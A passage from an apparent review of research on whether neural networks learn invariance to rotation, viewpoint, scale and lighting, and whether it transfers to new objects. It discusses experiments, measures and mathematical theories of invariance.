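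The exception was viewpoint, where the network did fairly well with new rendered objects but beat its control by only 13 percentage points on photographs. That figure is imprecise because each of the three runs seems to have used only about seventy pairs (every photograph score is a multiple of 1/210, to within rounding). The example of the turned mug would lead one to expect a weaker result for viewpoint.

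The control scores are a poor measure of what a network can learn from untransformed objects. Without transformations, the two pictures in a "same" pair should be identical in every pixel, so the control network could master its training by detecting any difference between two pictures. If it did, it would call every transformed pair "different" in the test and be right exactly half the time, which is very close to what happened. A fairer control would have trained on "same" pairs that differed in some irrelevant way, such as added visual noise.

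Detecting identical pictures would not have helped the seven classifying networks, because even the copies trained on a single pose had to put 250 different benches under one label.

### Picking the same object out of five

A classifier has no label for a guitar if it has trained only on benches, buses and the like. Biscione and Bowers therefore worked with the numbers in its last layer, called activations. They compared two sets of activations, a and b, by cosine similarity:

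C(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching activations, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of each set's overall size. Two sets with the same pattern score 1, even if every number in one is twice its counterpart in the other.

In each trial, the experimenters took a target object and five candidates, one of which was the same object, and randomly transformed them all. They counted the trial as correct if the network's activations for the matching candidate were the most similar to its activations for the target, so guessing would give 20 per cent. Over 100 trials per condition with new ShapeNet classes, networks trained on the relevant transformation scored about 70 per cent for viewpoint and about 90 per cent for every other transformation. With photographs, accuracy for viewpoint fell to about 60 per cent. The average fall over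 all transformations is less clear because the main text gives about 16 per cent and the appendix 6.5. In every case, networks trained on the transformation did better than copies trained without it.

These trials were easier than they may sound, because the experimenters drew the objects at random from the new classes. If they drew from all ten classes equally often, about two thirds of the trials contained no other object from the target's class. A network could often succeed by telling a guitar from a sofa, a bathtub and two lamps, and a rough outline may be enough for that. People's recognition depends least on viewpoint when objects have such different parts, so 70 per cent is a modest score. However, the study did not test people, who might also make mistakes with some of these plain grey shapes.

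### Training on one transformation does not confer another

Biscione and Bowers tested whether training on transformed objects teaches networks something general, such as that an object remains the same when its image changes. They gave each network the five-choice test with a transformation it had not been trained on. Networks trained on rotation, scale, position or viewpoint did about as badly on the others as networks trained on a single pose. Learning transferred only between brightness and contrast, probably because both change pixel values without moving anything.

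This also answers part of the objection to the same/different control. A network trained on rescaled objects had plenty of practice in ignoring differences between pictures but became no more tolerant of rotation, so the networks' learning was specific to the transformation they were trained on.

*S2P-Net* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small experiment. It introduces a network with a special structure for rotation and scale and compares it with an ordinary convolutional network. The ordinary network trained on pictures from four classes, turned through the full circle and varied in colour and lighting but never in size. On held-out pictures at their normal size, it was right 99.8 per cent of the time, averaged over twelve rotations. When the pictures shrank to 0.6 of their normal size, it was right 20.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing among four classes. It remained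 accurate when the pictures were enlarged. The test used a small set of pictures from classes the network had trained on, and a network that fails with familiar classes is even less likely to succeed with unfamiliar ones.

People use the same visual system to handle changes in size and rotation, but they have experience with both, so the result does not show that people have a general ability that networks lack. If people learn as these networks do, a learning account of human object constancy has to assume experience with each kind of change.

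### Adjusted invariance

Raw similarity gives a high score even to a useless network that responds to every picture in nearly the same way. Biscione and Bowers corrected for this with two averages. I is the average cosine similarity between an object in its standard pose and the same object transformed. U is the average similarity between one object in its standard pose and a different object transformed. Their adjusted invariance is

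(I − U) / (1 − U).

If I is 0.95 and U is 0.80, the adjusted invariance is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. The denominator is the largest possible difference between similarity within an object and similarity between objects, given U, and the network has achieved three quarters of it. If U were 0.94, the same high I would give only 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17.

This score is equivalent to the one Bouchacourt and colleagues used. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so substituting d = 1 − I and b = 1 − U into their (b − d)/b gives (I − U)/(1 − U). The figures from the two groups, who worked in the same year, are therefore on the same scale, though they come from different images.

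The correction matters most for untrained networks. With random weights, VGG11 had both a high I and a high U because it responded similarly to everything. Networks trained on transformed objects had a high I and a low U, and their adjusted invariance stayed high over most of the range of each transformation. In networks trained on a single pose, adjusted invariance dropped sharply after even a small change. Some of these networks also responded similarly to different objects once they were transformed, such as a car turned by 90 degrees and a horse turned by 5, although they still separated the same objects in the standard pose.

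### Fifty objects are enough

The networks trained on transformed objects had seen many more distinct pictures than the controls, which alone might have helped them. To test this, Biscione and Bowers repeated the training with 5, 50, 100 and 500 objects per class. Training the controls on more objects in a single pose did not improve their performance on the five-choice test and sometimes made it worse, so the benefit came from the transformations rather than the number of pictures.

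The number of objects made no visible difference to the networks trained on transformed objects either. Networks trained on 50 objects, five from each of ten classes, were about as invariant on new classes as those trained on 5,000. Each object appeared under many different transformations, so even a small set produced many images. For viewpoint alone, 50 objects seen from 90 positions make 4,500 images. A learner would need to see a few objects in many poses. People see the furniture and crockery they live with in this way, so such training is closer to their experience than a collection of millions of photographs is.

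### How far the result reaches

Each picture showed one untextured object on black, and even the photographs had their backgrounds removed. The experiments therefore did not test whether the learned invariance holds in cluttered scenes. In a real kitchen, for example, a network would also have to separate a mug from the shelf behind it.

The viewpoint test covered a limited range of views. The camera's inclination ran from 30 to 110 degrees, which by the usual convention means from fairly high above the object to slightly below it. The camera never looked straight down or straight up, and the objects never lay on their sides. The new ShapeNet objects were shown from the same 90 positions as the training objects. The results therefore show that the networks could handle new objects over a familiar range of views, but not how well they would recognise a chair seen from underneath. Researchers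 have separately studied whether a network can recognise an object in orientations it has seen only other objects take, by showing it some training objects in every orientation and others in only a few.

Retraining is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the invariance. A network might learn invariance to rotation from rendered buses and then train on upright photographs of dogs to name their breeds. Afterwards, it may no longer recognise the dogs when they are rotated, because the new training has overwritten the invariance. The earlier study of position found that invariance survived better when the new pictures were simpler than the old ones. Biscione and Bowers also point to methods that reduce forgetting, such as mixing old examples in with the new. People seem to have no such difficulty. Tarr and Pinker's subjects learned invented characters mostly in one orientation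 and could still name them correctly in others.

Biscione and Bowers conclude that networks do not need special architecture for these invariances, and suggest that the same may be true of people. The experiment supports the claim about networks, within the limits above. For people, it shows only that a general learning procedure could produce much of the ability from a modest amount of experience. It does not show whether humans or other animals learn the ability this way or are born with it.

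### A conflicting result and a dispute about distance

In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019) found that augmentation did not make the responses of any layer in their network more invariant than the raw pixels. The network had nine convolutional layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used strong augmentation, with shifts, rotations and rescaling as well as changes in brightness and contrast. They again scored each layer's invariance as (b − d)/b.

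They then put several altered copies of each picture into every training batch and added a loss term that rewarded similar activations for copies of the same picture. Invariance now rose with each layer except the last. Accuracy hardly changed (92.2 per cent against 91.5), and training took about 10 per cent longer. A network can evidently name pictures about equally well with or without this kind of internal invariance, which helps explain why training on labels alone does not necessarily produce it.

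Because the formula is the same, the disagreement with Biscione and Bowers comes from the networks, the pictures and the measure of distance. Hernández-García and colleagues used the mean squared difference between activations, which depends on how large the activations are overall. In a layer with only two units, a picture might give activations of 3 and 4, a brighter copy 6 and 8, and a picture of something else 4 and 3. The mean squared difference from the original picture is then 12.5 for the brighter copy but only 1 for the unrelated picture. By cosine similarity, the brighter copy is closer, at 1 compared with 0.96 for the unrelated picture.

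Biscione and Bowers made this argument in reply to a related 2019 paper by Hernández-García and König. When they recalculated their own results with Euclidean distance, which is also sensitive to overall size, their networks' invariance scores fell. Networks trained on transformed objects still scored well above those trained on a single pose. Hernández-García and König had not made that comparison, so their low scores don't rule out a substantial effect of training.

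The reply is convincing about brightness and contrast, which can easily make all the activations larger or smaller together. Cosine similarity suits the way a classifier uses its last layer, because doubling every activation roughly doubles every class score and seldom changes which is highest. The reply is less convincing about rotation, because there is no obvious reason why turning a picture should make all its activations larger or smaller together. The 2019 scores combined all the alterations into one number, so they don't measure how well the network tolerated rotation alone.

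Biscione and Bowers discuss another discrepancy. In 2021, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared how networks represented the similarities among categories when objects appeared at the top or the bottom of a picture, and found little agreement between the two positions. Biscione and Bowers again attribute this to the distance measure, and also to ImageNet training, which may not have shifted objects enough, but they did not test this explanation.

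### Augmentation or variation in the photographs

Networks in practical use learn from photographs, in which objects already vary in position, size and pose before augmentation. Bouchacourt and colleagues tried to separate this existing variation in ImageNet from the variation that augmentation adds. They first split the random resized crop into its parts and trained ResNet-18 with each.

| Augmentation | Accuracy on held-out photographs |
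|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Random zoom about the centre | 67.8% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.9% |
| Random shift of up to 30 per cent | 69.1% |
| The same shift with random zoom | 69.3% |
| Random resized crop | 70.1% |

Shifting the images gave most of the benefit, even though convolution is already supposed to handle changes in position. Adding random zoom to a large shift gave almost no further benefit. However, about 12 per cent of classes did worse with the random resized crop than without it, and accuracy on cassette players fell by 22 percentage points.

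However, accuracy is different from invariance, and the researchers found that augmentation only slightly increased the networks' internal tolerance of shifts. Training left the average tolerance of size changes the same as in the untrained network, and augmentation barely raised it. The researchers concluded that invariance comes mainly from the variation within the photographs.

To support this, they examined how photographs of one class differ. They took two photographs with the same label, altered one, and checked whether its internal representation moved closer to that of the other. If dogs in ImageNet differed mostly in how far they were tilted, rotating a photograph of one should often bring its representation closer to another's. No single alteration increased similarity across all classes, but the best alteration for each class raised it by 3.4 per cent on average. In 78 per cent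 of cases, the best alterations changed colour, brightness or some other aspect of appearance rather than geometry. Rotation ranked first for velvet, wool and handkerchiefs, which have no usual way up. The network was also more likely to have become more tolerant of the high-ranking alterations during training.

This pattern fits the results with rendered objects, where networks became invariant to whatever varied under a single label. But it is only a correlation, and nobody removed the tilted handkerchiefs from ImageNet to test whether tolerance of tilt disappeared. Scale does not fit the pattern well, because the main object filled from 31 to 74 per cent of the picture, yet average tolerance of size did not grow. Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that the role of scale remains unclear.

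Bouchacourt and colleagues' conclusion also conflicts with the suggestion that random crops make ImageNet networks tolerant of changes in position. Biscione and Bowers did not test that suggestion directly, because they never trained on ImageNet without crops. Their test was also much harder. They moved small, unfamiliar objects right across a black canvas, while Bouchacourt and colleagues shifted ordinary ImageNet photographs. Variation in the photographs may be enough for networks to tolerate moderate shifts of familiar objects, and crops may matter more for large shifts of unfamiliar ones. Training networks on ImageNet with and without crops, then giving both the canvas test, would show whether crops matter for those larger shifts.

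### Tests since 2025

The networks in these experiments are now old, and only Bouchacourt and colleagues included a vision transformer. Some of the tools needed to repeat the work on newer networks already exist. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides picture sets based on 30 findings from psychology. One set contains line drawings that the user can shift, turn, rescale or skew, and another uses the ETH-80 photographs to test viewpoint. For trained networks, Biscione and colleagues recommend checking whether two views of one object produce more similar activations than views of different objects, which avoids the damage done by retraining. They ran 15 networks, including several transformers, on nine of the 30 experiments, but did not include the invariance tests.

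*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2025) tested the late-2024 versions of three commercial models that answer questions about pictures: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used 22 of the MindSet tests, some of which covered recognition across viewpoints, and 29 clinical tests. All three models recognised familiar objects well from different viewpoints, but they did much worse than people at apparently simpler tasks, such as judging whether two lines were parallel. Good recognition across views therefore did not depend on a good sense of orientation.

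These older models were trained on enormous numbers of pictures from the internet, which presumably showed common objects from many sides. Their success therefore fits the prediction from the training experiments, but it cannot confirm that prediction, because the companies do not disclose the training pictures and no version of these models exists that was trained without the extra views.

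## Whether invariance learned on some objects carries over to others

Biscione and Bowers found that networks recognised new classes across rotations after training in which every object appeared in many poses. In everyday life, however, a child handles a few toys and sees them from every side, but sees heavy furniture from only a few directions, as Perin and Deny point out in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024). If a network can apply what it learned from the toys to an upturned armchair, it needs rotated views of only some objects; otherwise, its training has to include rotated views of everything it will need to recognise.

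Researchers test whether invariance carries over to other objects by dividing the training objects into two groups. Fully seen objects appear in every orientation, and partially seen objects in only a few. The network learns to name all of them, then has to name the partially seen objects in orientations that only the fully seen ones took during training. For example, it might have to name an upside-down armchair when the training images showed other objects upside down but never the armchair.

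The network has to train on both groups of objects together. If the partially seen objects came later, catastrophic interference could hide any transfer. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) used joint training for this reason in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*

### Common and rare classes

Many collections of photographs have thousands of examples of a few classes and only a handful of most others. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that learns to tolerate rotation in the common classes also tolerates it in the rare ones. They took Kuzushiji-49, which has 49 classes of handwritten characters from classical Japanese literature, and deleted examples until the size of each class was roughly proportional to one over the square of its rank by size. The largest class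 kept 4,828 examples, the second largest about 1,200, and the smallest 5.

The experimenters then rotated each character once, by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Data augmentation would have rotated it by a new angle each time it appeared in training, giving even the rare classes many rotations. Some characters may be easier than others to recognise when rotated, so the experimenters made 30 training sets, each with a different random choice of which classes were common.

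To measure invariance, they compared the probabilities that a network assigned to the 49 classes before and after a test character was rotated. If P(j) is the probability of class j for the original and Q(j) the probability for the rotated copy, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/Q(j)).

Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If rotation leaves these unchanged, D is 0. If they become 0.5 and 0.5, D is 0.37, and if they swap, D is 1.76. A lower average D over many characters and rotations means greater invariance.

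The average rose as classes became smaller, so the networks were much less invariant for rare characters than for common ones. The same happened when the experimenters varied background brightness or stroke thickness instead of the angle, and it happened in both convolutional designs they tried.

Rebalancing the training helped only partly. The networks trained on examples in their natural proportions for the first 30 of 50 passes through the data, then on every class equally often. This made them more invariant for classes of a given size, but they were still less invariant for rare classes than for common ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that resampling can repeat a rare class's five characters more often but can't show them at new angles.

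Rare classes had fewer characters as well as fewer rotations, and either could have caused the networks' weaker invariance on those classes. In a control experiment, every class started with exactly five handwritten characters, and the experimenters enlarged some classes only by adding more rotations of those five. The networks were still more invariant for the larger classes, which suggests that the number of rotations was the main cause.

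Even with the control, larger classes still supplied more training images. A network's predictions may be less confident for classes with few training images, and its probabilities may then shift after any disturbance. The measure also does not take into account whether the answer is right.

The training images contained information that could have helped with the rare classes. Zhou and colleagues trained a second network, without class labels, to alter pictures in the ways that pictures in the collection varied, and used the altered copies to augment the rare classes. On a collection of German traffic signs, this raised average accuracy, with every class counted equally, from 77.3 to 81.4 per cent with the best of their training methods. It also made networks more evenly invariant to background brightness and stroke thickness. They did not try it with rotation, because they knew of no model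 of this kind that had learned to rotate pictures. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species. Where it worked, it showed that a system could learn a transformation from common classes and apply it to rare ones, which ordinary training on labels had largely failed to do.

### When rotation gives away the answer

Training a network on transformed images of only some objects can do more harm than just leaving gaps in its invariance. Zaidi and colleagues trained networks to name 388 people from face photographs. Some people appeared in both normal and transformed photographs, and the rest only in normal ones. They trained a separate network for each of twelve transformations, including blur, noise, colour changes and in-plane rotation by 90 or 180 degrees.

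As more people's photographs were transformed in training, the networks got better at recognising transformed photographs of the others. For colour changes, transforming the photographs of a few people was enough. The improvement was substantial for blur, but only a few percentage points for rotation, even when nearly everyone had appeared rotated.

When only a few people appeared transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed photographs of those people almost perfectly. A shortcut could explain this accuracy. If only one person in the training set is ever upside down, a network can identify that person by detecting that the picture is upside down. The mistakes support this explanation, because when networks misidentified transformed photographs of other people, they mostly labelled them as someone who had appeared transformed in training. The networks had learned to use the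 transformation as evidence of identity instead of becoming invariant to it.

A network can learn each pose of an object separately, so its accuracy on objects it saw in every pose during training is poor evidence of invariance. Zaidi and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how invariant the individual units were only for people the network had not seen transformed during training.

### Combinations of category and viewpoint

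In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise the Thunderbird from the side. They arranged images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They held back one cell from every row and column for testing and trained networks on a growing share of the remaining cells. Each category and each viewpoint appeared equally often, and no category was shown from every viewpoint.

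One grid used photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six directions. Another used five car models in realistic computer-generated street scenes, with viewing directions divided into five steps of 18 degrees. Others used handwritten digits at nine sizes or in nine positions. The total number of training images stayed the same, so a training set with more combinations had fewer images of each.

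Training on more combinations substantially improved performance on combinations the networks had never seen, but slightly reduced it on new pictures of familiar combinations, presumably because each category now looked more varied. The experimenters checked that the improvement did not come merely from training views being closer in angle to the test views. As in the control by Zhou and colleagues, the variety of views mattered more than the number of pictures.

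Madan and colleagues compared two ways of predicting both category and viewpoint. A shared network used the same convolutional layers for both predictions, while separate networks had no layers in common. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but on unseen ones the separate networks did far better with all five convolutional designs tested. Doubling the number of units in each layer of the shared network did not close the gap.

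The likely reason is that the two tasks need opposite kinds of unit. A unit useful for naming a car should respond to one model from every side, while a unit useful for judging viewpoint should respond to one side of every model. Madan and colleagues scored each unit for selectivity (S) and invariance (I), and took √(S × I) as its degree of specialisation. For a category unit,

S = (a − b)/(a + b) and I = 1 − (highest − lowest),

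where a is its average response to its preferred category, b is its average response to the others, and the highest and lowest are its responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. For example, a unit might average 0.8 for the Thunderbird and 0.2 for other cars, and vary between 0.7 and 0.9 as the Thunderbird turns. S is then 0.6, I is 0.8, and its specialisation is about 0.69. Specialisation rose with the number of combinations in training and was higher in the separate networks, mirroring their accuracy on unseen combinations.

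These results are encouraging but cover a fairly easy form of the problem. In the richest training sets, each category appeared from every direction but one. The performance figures also combine accuracy on category and viewpoint, and neither accuracy rose consistently when measured alone.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, offer a mathematical reason why variety helps. With pairs of simple properties such as colour and shape, they found that training on many combinations pushed networks towards additive representations, in which each property contributes its own fixed list of numbers and the network adds the lists together. If cars and viewpoints worked this way, the representation of an unseen Thunderbird from the side would follow from three familiar ones:

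Thunderbird from the side = Thunderbird from the front − Lancer from the front + Lancer from the side.

With an additive representation, seeing each value of a property in two combinations is provably enough for perfect performance on all the others. More pictures of the same combinations did not help. CLIP and DINO, two families of models pretrained on very large image collections, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. Depth rotation may fit the additive pattern poorly, because turning a car to the side reveals different features from turning a mug.

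### Fifty objects in every orientation

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed test of depth rotation. Its networks learned to name 50 individual objects, so a network had to tell one aeroplane from 49 others. Between 10 and 40 of the objects were fully seen, in every three-dimensional orientation. The rest were partially seen, turning all the way round one axis but no more than about 14 degrees either way around the other two.

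Separate experiments used aeroplanes, cars, or block figures like those Shepard and Metzler used to study mental rotation. The block figures have no symmetry, so a network can't exploit the resemblance between an object's left and right sides. Each object had 4,000 pictures regardless of how many objects were fully seen. Cooper and colleagues trained four kinds of network from random weights: ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, a vision transformer, and CORnet-S, which is modelled on the brain and has some layers that feed back into themselves. They repeated each experiment five times with different objects in the fully seen group.

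All the networks learned to name every object in the orientations they had trained on. When tested on new orientations of objects they had seen in only some orientations, they were more accurate on average if they had seen more of the other objects in all orientations. Because the number of pictures stayed constant, the improvement must have come from the other objects' wider range of poses.

The average hides a sharp division, which Cooper and colleagues exposed by measuring accuracy separately for each small region of orientations. Networks did well above chance in three kinds of new orientation:

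- small turns away from an orientation in which the object had appeared
- in-plane rotations of a view in the training set
- views with a similar silhouette to one in the training set, such as an aeroplane from behind after training views from the front.

For most other depth rotations, accuracy was at or below chance (2 per cent). Increasing the number of fully seen objects mainly improved recognition of in-plane rotations. The pattern was the same for all four kinds of network.

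The experimenters also took the fully seen and partially seen objects from different categories. Seeing aeroplanes in every orientation helped networks recognise block figures in new orientations, and vice versa. Transfer therefore did not require the two groups to share a category, although it was again mostly limited to the same kinds of orientation.

Several checks produced similar results. Halving the number of pictures or starting from a network already trained on ImageNet made no real difference. When the experimenters added in-plane rotations of every training picture, networks became highly accurate in the orientations where they had already shown some transfer. This is unsurprising, since those orientations were now effectively part of the training set.

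The transfer to in-plane rotations seems to come from training on the fully seen objects, not from the networks' design. In *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) trained networks on up to 10,000 wire shapes resembling paper clips, all rotated about a single vertical axis. With enough training views, the networks recognised views in between, and they did better when trained on more shapes. But they did poorly when shapes were rotated about either of the other axes, including the line of sight (in-plane rotation). No shape had been rotated about those axes in training, so the networks had not learned an invariance that could transfer.

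### Predicting which orientations will succeed

Cooper and colleagues turned the three kinds of successful orientation into a formula. It relies on Euler's rotation theorem, by which a single turn about a single axis can take an object from any orientation to any other. Let φ be the angle of the turn from a training orientation to the new one, let e be its axis, and let c be the camera's line of sight, with e and c both of length 1. Two scores then describe the new orientation:

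A = the largest value of 1 − φ/180°

E = the largest value of |c · e|

Each takes the maximum over all the orientations in which the partially seen object appeared in training. A is higher for smaller turns, and a turn of 18 degrees scores 0.9. E measures how close the turn is to an in-plane rotation. It is 1 if the axis of rotation lies along the line of sight, 0.5 if the two are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at right angles.

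To account for silhouettes, the experimenters rotated every training orientation by a half turn that roughly preserves the object's outline, then calculated both scores again. They passed each of the four scores through an S-shaped curve and added the results. The curve allowed accuracy to stay low over much of the range and then rise steeply.

This sum correlated with the networks' actual accuracy across orientations at above 0.8 in every condition. A rule that predicted success only in the training orientations correlated very weakly with accuracy. For the block figures, the size of the turn was the best single predictor, while for aeroplanes and cars it was closeness to an in-plane rotation. Silhouettes mattered only in special cases, such as when partially seen aeroplanes appeared only from the front.

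The experimenters tuned three numbers in each of the four curves to make the correlation of 0.8 as high as possible, so it is better evidence that the three rules describe the pattern than that they would predict the results of a new experiment. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of accuracy, so a network whose accuracy rose from 2 to 6 per cent where the formula predicts a rise could have as high a correlation as one whose accuracy rose from 2 to 90 per cent.

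### Evidence from single units

To find out how the ability spreads, Cooper and colleagues examined the units in the layer just before the output. They compared each unit's average response to an object in the partially seen group's training orientations, r, with its average response to the same object in other orientations, q:

invariance = 1 − |q − r|/(q + r).

A unit scores 1 if it responds equally to both sets of orientations, and 0.5 if it responds at 0.9 to one set and 0.3 to the other. A silent unit would also respond equally to both, so the experimenters counted only cases in which both responses were strong.

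Networks were more invariant at the orientations where they transferred than at those where they failed, and networks with greater invariance recognised partially seen objects more accurately. Invariance for partially seen objects was also close to that for fully seen ones, with most differences within about 0.1. The partially seen objects had never appeared in these orientations, so training could not have produced their invariance directly.

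The proposed explanation is that different objects share features. For example, if a unit learns from fully seen aeroplanes to detect a certain shape of tail fin at many angles, it can also detect a similar fin on a partially seen aeroplane at those angles. Many of the units responded most strongly to similar-looking objects from the two groups and had similar patterns of response across orientations. This evidence is correlational, because nobody removed the shared units to see whether transfer disappeared.

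Results for the fully seen objects may help explain why invariance fails to carry over for most depth rotations. Networks named these objects almost perfectly in every orientation, but their units were much less invariant across the difficult orientations. The networks had apparently learned the nose and the side of a fully seen aeroplane as largely separate patterns, much as Zaidi and colleagues found that networks could recognise transformed faces without invariance. If so, the networks had little invariance to carry over to the partially seen objects.

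### Why some studies find transfer and others do not

These results seem to conflict with the strong transfer that Biscione and Bowers found, but the studies used different images and tasks.

| Study | What appeared transformed in training | Test | In-plane rotation | Depth rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscione and Bowers | Every object | Match a new object to one of five pictures | Strong transfer | Moderate transfer |
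| Zaidi and colleagues | Some people's faces, at one fixed angle | Name the other people at that angle | Very weak transfer | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Every class, but rare ones at few angles | Compare class probabilities before and after rotation | Weak for rare classes | Not tested |
| Madan and colleagues | Every category, with some views missing | Name category and viewpoint in missing views | Better with more combinations | Better with more combinations |
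| Cooper and colleagues | 10 to 40 of 50 objects, in every orientation | Name the other objects in new orientations | Good transfer | Mostly none |

Differences in coverage explain part of the disagreement. Biscione and Bowers rotated every training object, so rotation gave no clue to the right label and a network could not benefit from using it. In the experiment with 50 aeroplanes, only the fully seen aeroplanes appeared in some orientations during training. A network could learn to rule out the other aeroplanes in those orientations, and would then do worse than chance on the test pictures, which showed the other aeroplanes in those same orientations. The faces experiment provides direct evidence of this kind of mistake.

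But coverage can't fully explain the difference, because most in-plane rotations were also shown only on the fully seen aeroplanes, and networks still transferred to those rotations. Something about depth rotation itself must make transfer harder.

The results also depend on the test. Biscione and Bowers's five-choice test compared activations, and most of the wrong options came from other classes. Cooper and colleagues required the network to choose the right name from 50 for objects that closely resembled one another. That network's final layer had also learned the names of partially seen objects from a narrow range of orientations. An aeroplane's representation can shift enough for the network to misname it and still be closer to the representation of the same aeroplane in another view than to that of a bathtub.

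Measurements inside the networks support this. Both Zaidi and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues found that units were about as invariant for partially seen objects as for fully seen ones, except when very few faces had appeared transformed. Accuracy was much higher for the fully seen objects, because a network can also memorise how they look in each pose. Invariance therefore appears to transfer well when judged by internal responses but poorly when judged by accuracy. Forgetting during retraining can't explain the low accuracy of Cooper and colleagues' networks, because both groups of objects were in the training set throughout.

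The results for in-plane rotation conflict less than they seem to. Transfer was strong for rendered objects at many angles, in both the matching and naming tests, but very weak for faces at a single angle of 90 or 180 degrees. The spacing of the angles probably explains much of the difference. In an experiment with rotated digits, Perin and Deny found that networks recognised a digit in a missing pose only if the other angles were closely spaced. Faces are also harder to tell apart than many objects, which may have weakened transfer further.

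For depth rotation, the matching test was easier in another way. Biscione and Bowers used ten viewing directions, 36 degrees apart. If they drew the two views of an object independently, the directions would be within 36 degrees of identical or opposite in about six pairs out of ten. Those are roughly the pairs that might be easier to match, because the turn is small or the silhouettes are similar. The camera also stayed within a limited range of heights, while Cooper and colleagues used every orientation. Success on the easier pairs could account for much of the 70 per cent accuracy on new classes, but probably not all of it, because the networks' internal invariance remained high over most of the range of viewpoints.

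It is still unclear why ordinary training produces so little invariance to larger rotations in depth, even for objects that a network has seen from every side. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the cause may be self-occlusion, where one part of an object hides another. Siddiqui and colleagues chose wire shapes because these hide very little of themselves, and their networks still failed on new axes of rotation. However, those networks were not trained on any objects seen from every side, so this does not directly test the suggestion.

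Researchers also disagree about how similar objects must be for invariance to transfer. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, took CLIP and other large models already trained on photographs and trained them further on rendered objects from 54 classes. When only some classes varied in pose, size or other ways during this training, the models became more robust to that variation in very similar classes but much less so in others. Transfer between aeroplanes and block figures seems to contradict this. The results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of orientation, as the benefit to block figures was mostly limited to small turns and in-plane rotations.

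Giving the same networks both tests would settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could train one copy on 50 aeroplanes shown in every orientation and another on a mixture of aeroplanes shown in every orientation and aeroplanes shown in only some. They could then test both copies on matching new aeroplanes and naming familiar ones. If the first copy could match new aeroplanes across large depth rotations, uneven coverage of orientations would be the main obstacle. If neither could, the success of Biscione and Bowers's networks would be due more to easy comparisons.

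Like these networks, people recognise a new shape well when it turns in the picture plane, and they often fail to recognise an unfamiliar wire shape after a quarter turn in depth but recognise it from behind, where its outline is similar. But people do much better than the networks when an object with distinctive parts turns in depth, and Logothetis and Pauls's monkeys could often recognise objects from views between widely spaced training views.

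## Mathematical accounts of when invariance can be learned

Experiments on transfer between objects disagree, and two mathematical theories seem to disagree too. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues prove in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (2013) that a system can recognise a new object at any in-plane rotation after a single view, if it has stored pictures of another object rotating. Perin and Deny argue that ordinary networks trained on labels have no mechanism for applying a rotation seen in some classes to the others.

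### Recognising a new object from stored templates

In Anselmi and colleagues' theory, a system compares each new picture with stored pictures called templates, which need not resemble it. It compares two pictures by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the pixel values in matching positions and adding up the results.

Suppose a picture has only four pixels, arranged in a ring, so that a shift moves the last pixel to the first position. Four shifts return the picture to its starting position, as four quarter turns would. The system has been shown the template (3, 1, 0, 0) in all four positions and has stored each version. It then receives a new object, (1, 0, 2, 0), and later the same object shifted by one place, (0, 1, 0, 2).

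| Stored template | Dot product with the object | Dot product with the shifted object |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 3, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 3) | 1 | 6 |

The object gives 3, 2, 6 and 1, and shifting it gives the same four numbers in another order. Any pooling that ignores order, such as taking the sum or the largest value, therefore gives the same result for both pictures. This is online invariance, because the system had seen the object in only one position.

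To see why it works in general, write x for the object, t for the template and T for a rotation. Rotating both pictures in the same way keeps the same pixels paired, so it doesn't change their dot product. Starting from Tx · t, rotate both pictures back by T⁻¹, the rotation that undoes T:

Tx · t = x · T⁻¹t.

Rotating the object therefore has the same effect as rotating the template the opposite way. The store already contains the template at every rotation, so the rotated object gives the same numbers as the unrotated one, but with different templates. Each number reappears exactly once because rotations form a mathematical group, in which every rotation has an opposite and two rotations in a row make another rotation. The system can use the stored pictures without needing a formula for rotation.

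### Telling objects apart

A useful signature must also differ between objects, and some kinds of pooling discard too much information for that. With the same templates, the object (1, 2, 0, 0) gives 5, 6, 0 and 1. These values have the same sum, 12, and the same maximum, 6, as those for (1, 0, 2, 0), although the full lists differ. Anselmi and colleagues therefore propose keeping a histogram of the values, or summaries such as the average of their squares. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) adds that any nonlinear function of the dot products preserves invariance, provided it is the same for all the values pooled together and does not change over time.

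Even the full list can fail with a poor template. The template (1, 0, 0, 0) reads out one pixel at a time, so it gives 0, 0, 1 and 2 for both objects. Using more templates solves this, and Anselmi and colleagues prove that the number K needed to compare n objects grows slowly:

K ≥ (2/(cε²)) log(n/δ).

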